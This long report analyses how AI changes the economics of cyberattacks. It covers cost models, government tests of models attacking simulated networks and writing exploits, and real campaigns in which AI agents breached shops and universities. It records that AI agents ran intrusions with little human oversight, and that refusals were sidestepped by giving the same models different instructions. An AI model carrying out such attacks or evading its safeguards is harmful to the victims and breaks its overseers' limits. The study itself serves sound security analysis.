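An attack's chance of success can matter much more than its cost. In the first distribution, if the cost stays at $1,000 but AI doubles the success rate to 20%, losses more than double, to $2.44 billion, because attackers take more from the rich organisations and also reach smaller ones. A tool that makes attacks slightly more reliable could therefore do more damage than one that makes them ten times cheaper.

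Lower costs alone may raise the success rate, since $1,000 now buys ten attempts at the same organisation. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 65% of the time. But attempts are rarely independent, since an attack that failed because the victim had patched the flaw will fail again if repeated.

Attackers often can't tell what a victim is worth, so they have to go by the average. In the first distribution, an average attack brings in $1,382. If an attack costs $1,500, nobody attacks. If it costs $1,300, it pays to attack all one million organisations, and losses jump from nothing to $1.38 billion. A small fall in cost can therefore cause great harm if it takes the cost below the average return, with no attacks beforehand to serve as a warning.

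Lower costs can also make no difference when experts are scarce. Suppose there are only enough experts for 10,000 attacks. They choose the 10,000 richest organisations, and expected losses are about $920 million. Cheaper software doesn't change these losses if each attack still takes as much of an expert's time. If AI lets each expert run ten times as many attacks, losses rise to $1.15 billion. This is a good reason for OpenAI to ask whether a model removes a bottleneck, not only whether it saves money.

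Finally, victims often lose more than attackers gain. According to Murphy and Stone, WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak in 2017, caused more than $4 billion in economic losses, while victims paid roughly $250,000. Suppose that every successful break-in in the first distribution also costs the victim $5,000 in repairs and lost business. When the cost of attacking falls from $1,000 to $100, successful break-ins rise from 10,000 to 100,000, and total losses rise from $1.20 billion to $1.88 billion. That is an increase of 57%, compared with 20% without these extra costs. When disruption accounts for a larger share of the harm, total harm rises more nearly in proportion to the number of victims.

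### Going wide or going deep

In his 2010 paper, Herley divides attacks by how their costs grow. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs little more when it reaches twice as many people. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so reaching twice as many costs twice as much. He cites a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. At the minimum wage, $2,800 would pay for an hour's work on each of only 386 victims.

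To earn as much as the spammer, the targeted attacker has to match the product

number of people reached × share who fall for it × average taking.

Personal attention does raise an attack's success rate. In an experiment that Herley cites, 72% of people fell for targeted phishing emails, compared with 16% for generic ones. But a success rate 4.5 times higher cannot make up for reaching about 900,000 times fewer people. The targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are visibly much richer than average, and can ignore almost everyone else.

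Language models could weaken this trade-off by supplying the effort that each victim requires. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attacks could become both wide and deep. They describe the value of an attack as

(profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

This formula helps explain why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. Suppose each user is worth $1 to an attacker. An exploit for a program with 10 million users costs $100,000, and one for a program with 10,000 users costs $20,000. The first exploit makes $9.9 million and the second loses $10,000. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, the first becomes less than 1% more profitable, but the second makes $8,000. A great many programs are like the second one, and nobody may ever have looked for flaws in them, so attacks on them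 could be both novel and cheap.

The researchers tried this on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. For $270, a model flagged 54 as vulnerable. People checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of which had severe flaws. The researchers thought such attacks were very unlikely to be profitable with the models and prices of early 2025. They noted that even companies with millions of users paid an average reward of only $501 for reports of similar flaws. They expected attacks to become more profitable as models became cheaper.

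Models might also let attackers make more money from each victim. Ransomware attackers make the same demand of everyone because reading each victim's files would take too long. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues gave a model the emails of about 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Finding that one secret would have been expensive at the time, because searching the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

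Finding profitable victims adds to an attacker's costs. In the article on cyber-crime and scale, Herley considers an attacker for whom one person in 10,000 is a suitable victim and who needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker has to find signs that are about 500 times more common among suitable victims than among others. By comparison, a positive mammogram is only about 14 times more common among women with breast cancer than among women without it. If attacks become ten times cheaper, the attacker can be less choosy, because one success in 200 is enough and the signs need to be only about 50 times more common. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes a similar point about unreliable AI agents, whose many failures hardly matter if each attempt costs very little.

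### Getting the money out

Attackers who gain access to a system still have to turn that access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who accept a reversible payment and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley notes that each mule can be used only once or twice and concludes that the supply of mules, not of passwords, limits this kind of theft. If so, making passwords cheaper to steal would mostly leave thieves with more passwords they can't use.

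Ransomware avoids this problem because the victim pays the criminal directly, but victims can refuse. That may be why ransom payments hardly grew in 2025 even though criminals claimed many more attacks. Breaking in is not the main limit on what criminals earn in either case.

Early evidence on AI is consistent with this. According to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, the researchers Ben Collier, Jack Hughes and Daniel Thomas found that "vibe coding", in which an AI writes software from plain instructions, had so far made little difference to the cybercrime business. The lower levels of that business were already heavily automated, so the cost of writing code may not have been holding anyone back.

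Attackers also compete with one another. Herley explains that mass attacks increase the supply of stolen passwords and hijacked computers, which lowers their prices. In the worked example, suppose that so many criminals attack the million organisations that they can turn only a tenth of what they steal into cash. The cut-off then returns to $10,000, so cheaper attacks don't change who is worth attacking. But competition protects victims only if it deters criminals from attacking, because a company whose customer records sell for almost nothing has still lost them.

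### Getting noticed

An attack on millions of people is hard to hide, so defenders learn to recognise it. Herley adds that it alerts rival criminals. Florêncio and Herley also point out that a thief who gets past a bank's customer must then get past every one of the bank's fraud checks.

A small improvement in detection can offset a large fall in the cost of attacks when money is concentrated in a few rich organisations, but it offsets much less when money is spread among many small ones. Suppose the wave of $100 attacks attracts so much attention that the success rate falls from 10% to 8%. Under the concentrated distribution, expected losses are then about $1.09 billion, slightly less than before attacks became cheaper. Under the spread-out distribution, they are $128 million, still more than six times the original figure.

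AI might make mass attacks harder to recognise by varying them from one victim to the next. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues expect language models to rewrite malicious code without following fixed rules, which would make the code harder for antivirus software to identify. This example assumes that detection stops 2% of attempts, but attackers will try to lower that share.

### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use the same models. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their simplest model a system has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. The attacker can expect to be left with

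*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

zero-days. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine that the defender missed. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and at 100 there is nothing left to exploit. More effort on both sides first helps the attacker, who benefits from gaps in the defence, and later helps the defender, who closes them.

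Garfinkel and Dafoe think automation could favour either attackers or defenders in the short term. Extra effort may favour attackers at first, but automated tools may also lead both sides to the same flaws, which favours defenders. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues expect AI to benefit attackers more in the short term, partly for economic reasons, but they think a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage.

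The flaw-finding model applies less well to attacks that use known techniques, like the one on Equifax, because their success depends on whether the victim has installed an existing patch. Murphy and Stone object that such models assume defenders recognise the risk and can respond in time, when many companies don't or can't.

In the worked example, suppose that attacks cost $100 under the first distribution, but every organisation gets AI defences that cut the success rate from 10% to 1%. The cut-off is $10,000 again, and losses are only $115 million, a tenth of the original $1.15 billion. If only organisations worth more than $10,000 get these defences, total losses are about $345 million. That is still a large improvement, but $230 million of the losses now falls on small organisations that were not worth attacking before.

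Attackers will also respond to better defences. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much to spend on AI. In the model, the attacker's AI can strengthen attacks directly or wear down the defender's AI. The more the defender has invested, the more there is to wear down, so defensive spending increases the attacker's return on AI. Estimates of the benefit of defensive spending are therefore too high if they assume attackers will carry on as before, though this does not make the spending a waste. Estimates that leave out defence altogether overstate the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves it out and describes its estimate of harm from AI attacks as an upper bound.

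### Attackers who don't need a profit

The rule *pV* > *C* describes attackers who want money. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes them from state attackers preparing to cause disruption, who may care little what an attack costs. Criminals spread their efforts across poorly defended targets and tend to avoid the systems that a whole industry shares, because those are well guarded and attacking them invites retaliation. A state might attack such a system because of the damage that would cause.

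Cheaper attacks may have little effect on whether a state attacks a power grid or a payment system, since it could already afford to. They could still let the same team run more operations if it had been short of staff. Past attacks are a poor guide to the danger from states. Criminals carried out most of them, and none caused a disaster, mainly because disaster wasn't profitable.

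## How far has AI cut the cost of known attacks in tests?

Whether an attack is profitable depends partly on *C*, the cost of trying it. Researchers have measured how far AI has reduced *C* for known techniques by pricing individual parts of the attack chain: moving through a network after a break-in, writing an exploit for a publicly known flaw, and searching a real organisation's computers for weaknesses.

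### From test scores to costs

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a method for turning test scores into claims about cost. They started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts in more than 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven typical attack chains from these and other incident records: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two common attacks on websites, and zero-day attacks.

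They then looked for bottlenecks by having ten of Google's offensive security experts estimate what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including the Equifax breach, without AI. For each stage, the experts gave the direct expenses and the number of days a Google expert of median skill would need. The researchers priced this labour at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Weaponization, which means preparing the code and other tools for the attack, was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks. It took 36% of the resources on average, or about $207,000. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and took 19%. In the large data breaches, the effort was spread more evenly across the stages.

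These shares limit how much AI can save at any one stage. If weaponization became free, an attack with the average shares would still cost 64% as much as before. If reconnaissance became free too, the attack would cost 45% as much.

The researchers tested AI at the bottlenecks with 50 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player must break into a practice system and find hidden text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 Google model, could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: six of the ten easiest, four of the 28 of medium difficulty and one of the 12 hard ones. It did best on challenges about avoiding detection and identification, with a 40% success rate, and worst on exploiting vulnerabilities, with about 6%.

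An attacker doesn't have to pay an expert for work that a model does reliably. The method therefore aims to give each model a "cost differential score" by comparing its time with that of a human without AI, and by considering how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. For Gemini, however, the researchers published only success rates and a chart of the stages where AI might save money, with no dollar figures. A 40% success rate does not make a stage 40% cheaper, because the saving could be close to zero if an expert has to check every attempt and finish the failed ones.

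Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) concluded in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities". According to the longer paper, the models would mainly add speed and scale. Newer models have since scored much higher than Gemini.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests a longer stretch of the attack chain. It has built a simulated corporate network, called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Models start inside the network, as if someone had already broken in, and get up to 100 million tokens per run. (Tokens are the small chunks of text that models read and write, and developers charge by the token.)

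In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in six of ten runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten runs, which no model had done before. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps and completed one run in ten (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed six and seven runs.

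Kimi K3 is close to the bulk model imagined earlier. The two institutes judged that, once given a way in, it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But in a separate test on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

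AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full 100-million-token run on this network at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. But GLM-5.2 only reached step 11 on average and DeepSeek did worse, so these are mostly prices for unfinished attacks. AISI did not give prices for the models that finish most often.

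AISI's figures for shorter tasks are a better guide to falling costs, because they cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so the cost of an attempt is also the cost of a success. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and performed about as well overall, cost $0.28, a 45-fold fall at advertised prices. The saving was much smaller for GLM-5.2, which cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. These figures only compare AI models with each other, on tasks that were easy for both.

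On harder tasks, the cost per success also depends on how long the model is allowed to run. In tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. It found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If a $10 run succeeds 20% of the time and each doubling adds five percentage points, a success costs $50 with $10 runs, $80 with $20 runs and $133 with $40 runs. Repeating short runs is therefore cheaper than using longer ones, unless the task is too long for a short run to finish.

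Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a run costs the same with both models, the higher success rate alone cuts the cost per success by more than half.

### Writing exploits for public flaws

Once a company publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find the flaw it fixed. Doing this by hand has been slow, specialised work. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis of 25 n-days (publicly known flaws), 16 of which took a month or more to exploit.

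Anthropic researchers gave several of the company's models 18 recent patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, with three attempts at each. Mythos Preview wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two. The models attacked the engine running by itself, not inside the full browser.

The second experiment was harder because it used 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. A successful exploit had to turn an ordinary user's limited rights into full control of the machine. Mythos Preview found a way to crash the machine through 18 of the patched flaws for about $2,200 in total. It built eight complete exploits for $15,700.

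The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that produce one. Three attempts at each of 21 patches make 63 attempts, at about $249 each. They yielded eight different exploits, so the cost per exploit is

$249 ÷ (8/63) ≈ $1,960.

The cost per attempt would therefore understate the cost of a working exploit almost eightfold. If the $2,200 spent on crashes was a separate expense, each exploit cost about $2,240. Most of the money went into the last part of the work, since a crash cost about $120, a sixteenth of the price of a complete exploit.

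Xiao and colleagues did not time human experts on the same patches, so the saving has to be estimated. At DeepMind's labour rate of $500,000 a year, $2,000 pays for about one working day. If an expert needed two to four weeks per exploit, the model would cut the cost of this step by 90 to 95%. But the month or more in the 2020 analysis is the time before an exploit appeared, and for most of it nobody may have been working on one.

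Results for Linux are similar. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Mythos Preview went through 100 publicly known flaws in the core of Linux, picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote exploits for more than half. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000, while skilled people have typically needed days to weeks for such work. That cost is for a single success and excludes failed attempts, which the Windows average includes.

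Simple flaws cost far less to exploit. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes an AI agent that writes exploits for four familiar types of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. The agent's model cost averaged about 8 cents for each package it exploited. A Windows exploit cost more than 20,000 times as much, so saying that AI has reduced "the cost of an exploit" to some figure means little without naming the target.

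Success rates are also hard to compare across tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early experiment in which an agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of publicly known flaws, while GPT-3.5 and commercial vulnerability scanners exploited none. Mythos Preview is a far more capable model than GPT-4, but its success rate on a different set of flaws, in Firefox, was lower, at eight out of 18.

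### AI agents against human testers

Organisations pay penetration testers to look for ways into their systems. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) set ten of these testers and several AI agents to work on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The human testers relied largely on known techniques, such as trying default passwords and attacking outdated servers. Each received $2,000 and was asked to work for at least ten hours.

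The researchers tested two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS, one using GPT-5 throughout and the other combining several models. The multi-model version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, in a scoring system that rewarded serious and technically difficult findings.

The study's summary compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional. However, the $18 version used GPT-5 alone and did noticeably worse. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. The table compares the costs of ten hours' work, assuming that the agents' hourly cost stayed constant and the people earned $60 an hour.

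| Tester | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Average professional | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |
| The two professionals with most findings | 13 each | $600 each | $46 |

By this measure, the better agent cost about a quarter less than the average professional but more than the two most productive ones. The cheaper agent saved about two thirds, but almost half of its reports were wrong. The findings also differ in value. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS missed because it could only type commands. But working only through typed commands also helped ARTEMIS break into an old server that the professionals had given up on when their browsers refused to load the page.

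The models in this trial date from 2025, and prices and abilities have changed a lot since then. At $60 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in AISI's simulated network would cost $1,200. A model that completes six runs in ten would be cheaper than an expert who always succeeds, as long as each run costs less than $720. The older Claude models' runs cost $85, which suggests that a run with a current model probably costs well under $720.

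The estimated saving on exploits also depends on the wage used. With Google's salaries, it is 90 to 95%. At $60 an hour, two to four weeks of work costs $4,800 to $9,600, so a $2,000 Windows exploit saves 58 to 79%, though people who can write such exploits probably earn more than the average tester.

### What the prices leave out

Nearly all of these figures cover only the cost of tokens, not the work of setting up the model and dealing with its results. Before the Windows experiment, Xiao and colleagues prepared the files for the model to analyse, a machine to attack and an automatic check of whether each exploit worked. A criminal would need something similar but could reuse it. Some of the tools are also free, such as ARTEMIS, whose code Lin and colleagues published.

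Human judgement can cost more than running the model. When AISI had models look for weaknesses in one of its own computing environments, one used under £150 in tokens to find a route to other users' data, and the whole project used less than £1,000. But AISI badly underestimated the work of having models analyse source code. This became the most labour-intensive method because AISI's most experienced engineers had to separate the important reports from the noise. Attackers may need less of this labour because they can try an attack to see whether it works, though trying it on a real target may give them away.

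Refusals also add costs that some tests leave out. Anthropic and the two government institutes switched off the safeguards of the US companies' models for their tests. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) notes that refusals reduce the number of usable attempts at writing exploits. But refusals may not stop an attacker for long. Two of the agents that Lin and colleagues tested refused to take part, while ARTEMIS used the same underlying models with different instructions and had no refusals.

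Defenders were mostly absent from the tests. AISI's simulated networks have no security staff, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. At the university, the IT department knew about the trial and approved suspicious actions it would normally have blocked. Irregular's tests suggest that the lack of defenders matters, because GPT-6 Astra has improved least at evading detection. It succeeded at this 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its success rate at exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. It also failed to break into any fully hardened target.

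The tests also leave out how attackers first gain access and how they make money from an intrusion. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the victim's machine, and AISI's test networks provide initial access. Criminals can buy such access, at an average price of $439 in 2026. Suppose that a run costs $85, that six in ten succeed, that each failure alerts the victim and wastes the purchased access, and that 28% of victims pay a ransom, as in 2025. Each completed intrusion then costs about $870 and each paying victim about $3,100, before any human labour. Making the AI free would reduce these costs by only 16%, while making it succeed every time would reduce them by 40%.

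## What have cheap AI-run attacks done so far?

Tests can show what an AI attack costs, but not whether anyone can run cheap AI attacks on real organisations and profit from them. Criminals have now tried this on a large scale, and some left records of their work open to the public.

### A hundred companies for $5,000

On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to attack online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker coordinated the agents with a free program called Cairn but left its control panels unprotected. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge discovered the campaign by searching the internet for Cairn panels. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) explains that an operator gives Cairn a target and a goal. The agents then decide what to try next and post what they learn on a shared board, where the operator can add hints.

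Fagerland linked 14 panels and more than 1,100 attack projects to this hacker, who may be a group. The tasks seem to have come from an automated pipeline. In one typical task, the hacker told the agents that the sites were real shops and that software had already checked that customers could place orders. So the hacker had automated part of the search for profitable victims as well as the break-ins.

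By mid-October, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies, according to the Reuters investigation that Claims Journal republished. Fagerland estimated that they had used about $5,000 worth of tokens. In round numbers:

success rate = 100 / 1,200 ≈ 8%

cost per attempt = $5,000 / 1,200 ≈ $4

cost per breach = $5,000 / 100 = $50.

The dollar figures are rough because NorForge never saw how many tokens the agents used, as Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) points out. The company estimated that a project cost about $5 on average, including failures, and that about 10% succeeded, which also gives $50 per breach. The success rate is uncertain too, because some attempts may still have been running at the time of the count and groups of attackers defined a completed operation differently.

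Even if the true cost were five times higher, a breach would cost $250, well below the $439 that criminals paid on average for access to a company in 2026. But access to a shop's website may be worth less than access to a company's internal network. The $5,000 also leaves out servers, the hacker's time and the cost of turning access into money.

The agents' hundred successful break-ins took about 23 hours each on average, or about 2,300 hours in total. That is more than most people work in a year, but the agents finished them in about three weeks while also making some 1,100 other attempts. A skilled person might have been quicker at each site but could not have worked on so many at once. Murphy and Stone predicted that the shortage of attackers would ease in this way.

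Reuters reported that the hacker appeared to use both DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's Claude Code. However, Claude Code is a program for running coding agents, and it can run other companies' models. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, notes that one agent's name suggests a set-up compatible with Claude Code that ran a cheap DeepSeek model. Names are weak evidence, as Fagerland stresses, but if Fadda's reading is right, stricter safeguards on Anthropic's models might not have prevented the campaign.

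### Were the flaws new?

It is unclear whether any of the flaws in the shops' websites were new to defenders. Fadda mentions malicious file uploads and SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in ordinary input. Attackers have used both for decades.

Reuters described one break-in in more detail. The agents found no weakness in a big company's main application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel open to the internet. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had tricked the server into running their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in cybersecurity for almost 30 years, was impressed. The weakness may have been a publicly known flaw that the company had failed to patch, or a mistake in its own software that nobody had noticed. If it was an unnoticed mistake, the attack was literally new, even if many other websites have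 had the same type of flaw.

Cairn's agents did use a zero-day in another campaign, which targeted universities in East Asia from 8 September. According to Amazon's investigation, summarised in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026), the agents spent almost a full day failing to break in with known techniques. They worked on one database server for about 16 hours, and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. They then turned to a medical imaging application and found a previously unknown flaw in how it handled uploaded files. About 11 minutes after they started mapping the application's functions, they could write files of their choice to the server. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since added the flaw to its list, according to *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin,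 2026).

The operator gave the agents only a list of addresses and the goal of gaining control of a machine. The agents tried known techniques first and found something new when those failed. The bulk model imagined earlier never finds an unknown flaw, but actual agents may, and an attacker who wants a cheap break-in has no reason to care whether the flaw is new.

### What the victims lost

There is little public evidence of damage from the campaign against the shops, despite more than 100 breaches. Deere, which makes farm equipment, told Reuters that it had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attackers had reached only a standalone site with product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Reporters could not determine how much data the hacker had taken,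 according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026).

The damage may come later. Fagerland thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to payment systems and make money from it. If the hacker sold access to 100 companies at the average price of $439, they would make $43,900, almost nine times the cost of the tokens. That estimate is probably too high, since cheap access was already in oversupply.

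Other AI-run attacks have done clearer harm. In September 2026, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented a campaign in which attackers breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records. In August, it found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, an AI coding tool, to break into seven organisations. In October, attackers using an AI agent broke into accounts at OpenCode, an AI coding platform. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the breach affected 1.4% of OpenCode's users and that some lost as much as $1,700. Hugging Face, an AI company, fought off an attack by an autonomous agent in July.

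### Two campaigns from 2025

In 2025, Anthropic reported two large campaigns in which attackers misused its models. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, while still directing much of the operation. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems, broke into company networks, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes tailored to each victim.

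The ransom demands went up to $500,000. If all 17 organisations had faced the highest demand and 28% had paid, the share of ransomware victims who paid in 2025, the criminal would have collected about $2.4 million. Even this generous estimate is only 0.3% of the $820 million in ransom payments that Chainalysis traced for that year. A campaign can seriously harm its victims without noticeably changing total ransom payments.

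The second campaign was espionage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work in attacks on government agencies, technology companies and other valuable targets. The AI found vulnerabilities, moved through networks and copied data out with little human oversight.

If a team does only 10–20% of the work itself, it could in theory run five to ten times as many operations with the same staff. The real gain is probably smaller, because the tasks left to people may be the slowest or need the most skill.

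| Campaign | What people did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | Directed much of the operation | 17 organisations hit, with demands of up to $500,000 |
| Espionage, 2025 | 10–20% of the tactical work | Data taken from valuable targets |
| Universities, from 8 September 2026 | Set the goal and stepped in for one session | Control of a server through a zero-day |
| Online shops, from 25 September 2026 | Chose targets and wrote brief instructions | More than 100 companies breached, losses unknown |

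People did less of the work in the later campaigns, but these cases cannot establish a trend because they differ in aims and in how investigators found them.

### Have the totals moved?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. During that period, "highly significant" incidents in the UK, meaning those with a serious impact on government, people or the economy, rose by 50% in a year, according to *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (Jarnecki, 2025). Ransomware groups also claimed 50% more attacks in 2025, though the payments that Chainalysis traced hardly changed. These increases fit the forecast but are not evidence that AI caused them.

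The clearest change in 2026 has been that companies are fixing more flaws. At the launch of the NCSC's annual report in November, Martin reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Martin had reported much the same in September, three days before the campaign against the shops began (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Attacks may still have increased by a smaller amount.

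NCSC nevertheless expects attacks to increase. Its head, Richard Horne, warned in November of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He was concerned that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, though he did not expect AI to invent new kinds of attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise predicts faster, larger-scale and more efficient attacks, with little change in what attackers want. These warnings support counting attacks that use known techniques, even though the rise had not yet appeared in the totals. NCSC also observed that state-linked hackers often exploit flaws that already have a patch.

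On 1 December, the NCSC issued a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It came after an AISI test on Zero Energy, a new simulated company network that follows many good security practices and contains no deliberately planted flaw. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) gives the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed the attack in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

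NCSC concluded that the latest models could possibly, or even probably, compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of its security standards. It thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. But the test network had no security staff, and a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

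The December assessment is a judgement, based on tests, about what attackers could do. It does not count actual attacks, but it makes older incident figures a poorer guide to the future. This is because a model that always fails at a task adds nothing to those figures, yet its successor may succeed every time a few months later.

### Why the effect of AI is hard to measure

Investigators mostly learn about AI-run attacks when the attackers are careless. Fagerland and Amazon found unprotected Cairn panels, and Gambit recovered a server an attacker had used. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaigns because the attackers used its models. An attacker who runs a downloaded model and protects the control panel could avoid detection by all of these methods. Fagerland saw no obvious state-sponsored activity on the panels, but he assumed that state hackers would know how to secure theirs.

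A company that discovers a break-in on its website may also be unable to tell whether a person or an AI agent did it. Many victims say nothing publicly. Of the more than 100 companies in the September campaign, Deere, SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged an incident to Reuters, and Cummins said it was investigating. Most of the others did not reply.

News and company reports can also overstate the role of AI, because security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe and an AI-run break-in is more newsworthy than an ordinary one. Some attackers would have broken into the same companies with older tools, so a count of AI-run incidents rightly includes some attacks that caused no additional harm.

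Better defence can hide an increase in attacks. If AI makes attackers more active and defenders more effective, the number of breaches may not change, though the damage could still shift towards organisations that are slow to patch.

The available measures also capture different things. Ransom payments exclude espionage and credit card theft. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first exploitation shows how fast attackers work, but not how many victims they reach. Insurance claims exclude uninsured companies, which may include many of the small firms that cheap attacks make profitable to target.

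Sceptics of a large effect still have a good case. More than two years after NCSC's forecast, British experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the discovery of flaws. Most companies that described the damage from the September campaign said it was limited. Collier, Hughes and Thomas also found that vibe coding had barely changed the cybercrime business. Some of the most alarming cases involved basic methods. When models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, most of them got in by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

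These points are evidence against the claim that AI has already caused a large rise in total harm. They are weaker evidence about 2027, because the cheapest and most autonomous campaigns date from the autumn of 2026 and the criminals behind them may not yet have used all the access they gained. NCSC expects downloadable models to match the latest Astra models during 2027. If incidents and losses stay roughly flat after that, it will be much harder to argue that cheap attacks alone justify strict safeguards.

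## What happened when earlier attack tools became cheap?

**Commoditisation** is the process by which a scarce attack method becomes a cheap product or service. It has happened several times, and researchers have years of data on some of the cases. These cases are useful for checking whether cheaper attacks reliably lead to more harm.

### Tools made for testers

The longest-running dispute is over Metasploit, a free toolkit that has collected working exploits since 2003 and makes them easy to run. Security testers use it to check whether a client's systems are really vulnerable. Critics complained that it also gave exploits to people who could not have written them. Its supporters replied that serious attackers already had exploits, and that many companies ignored a flaw until someone showed that it could be exploited.

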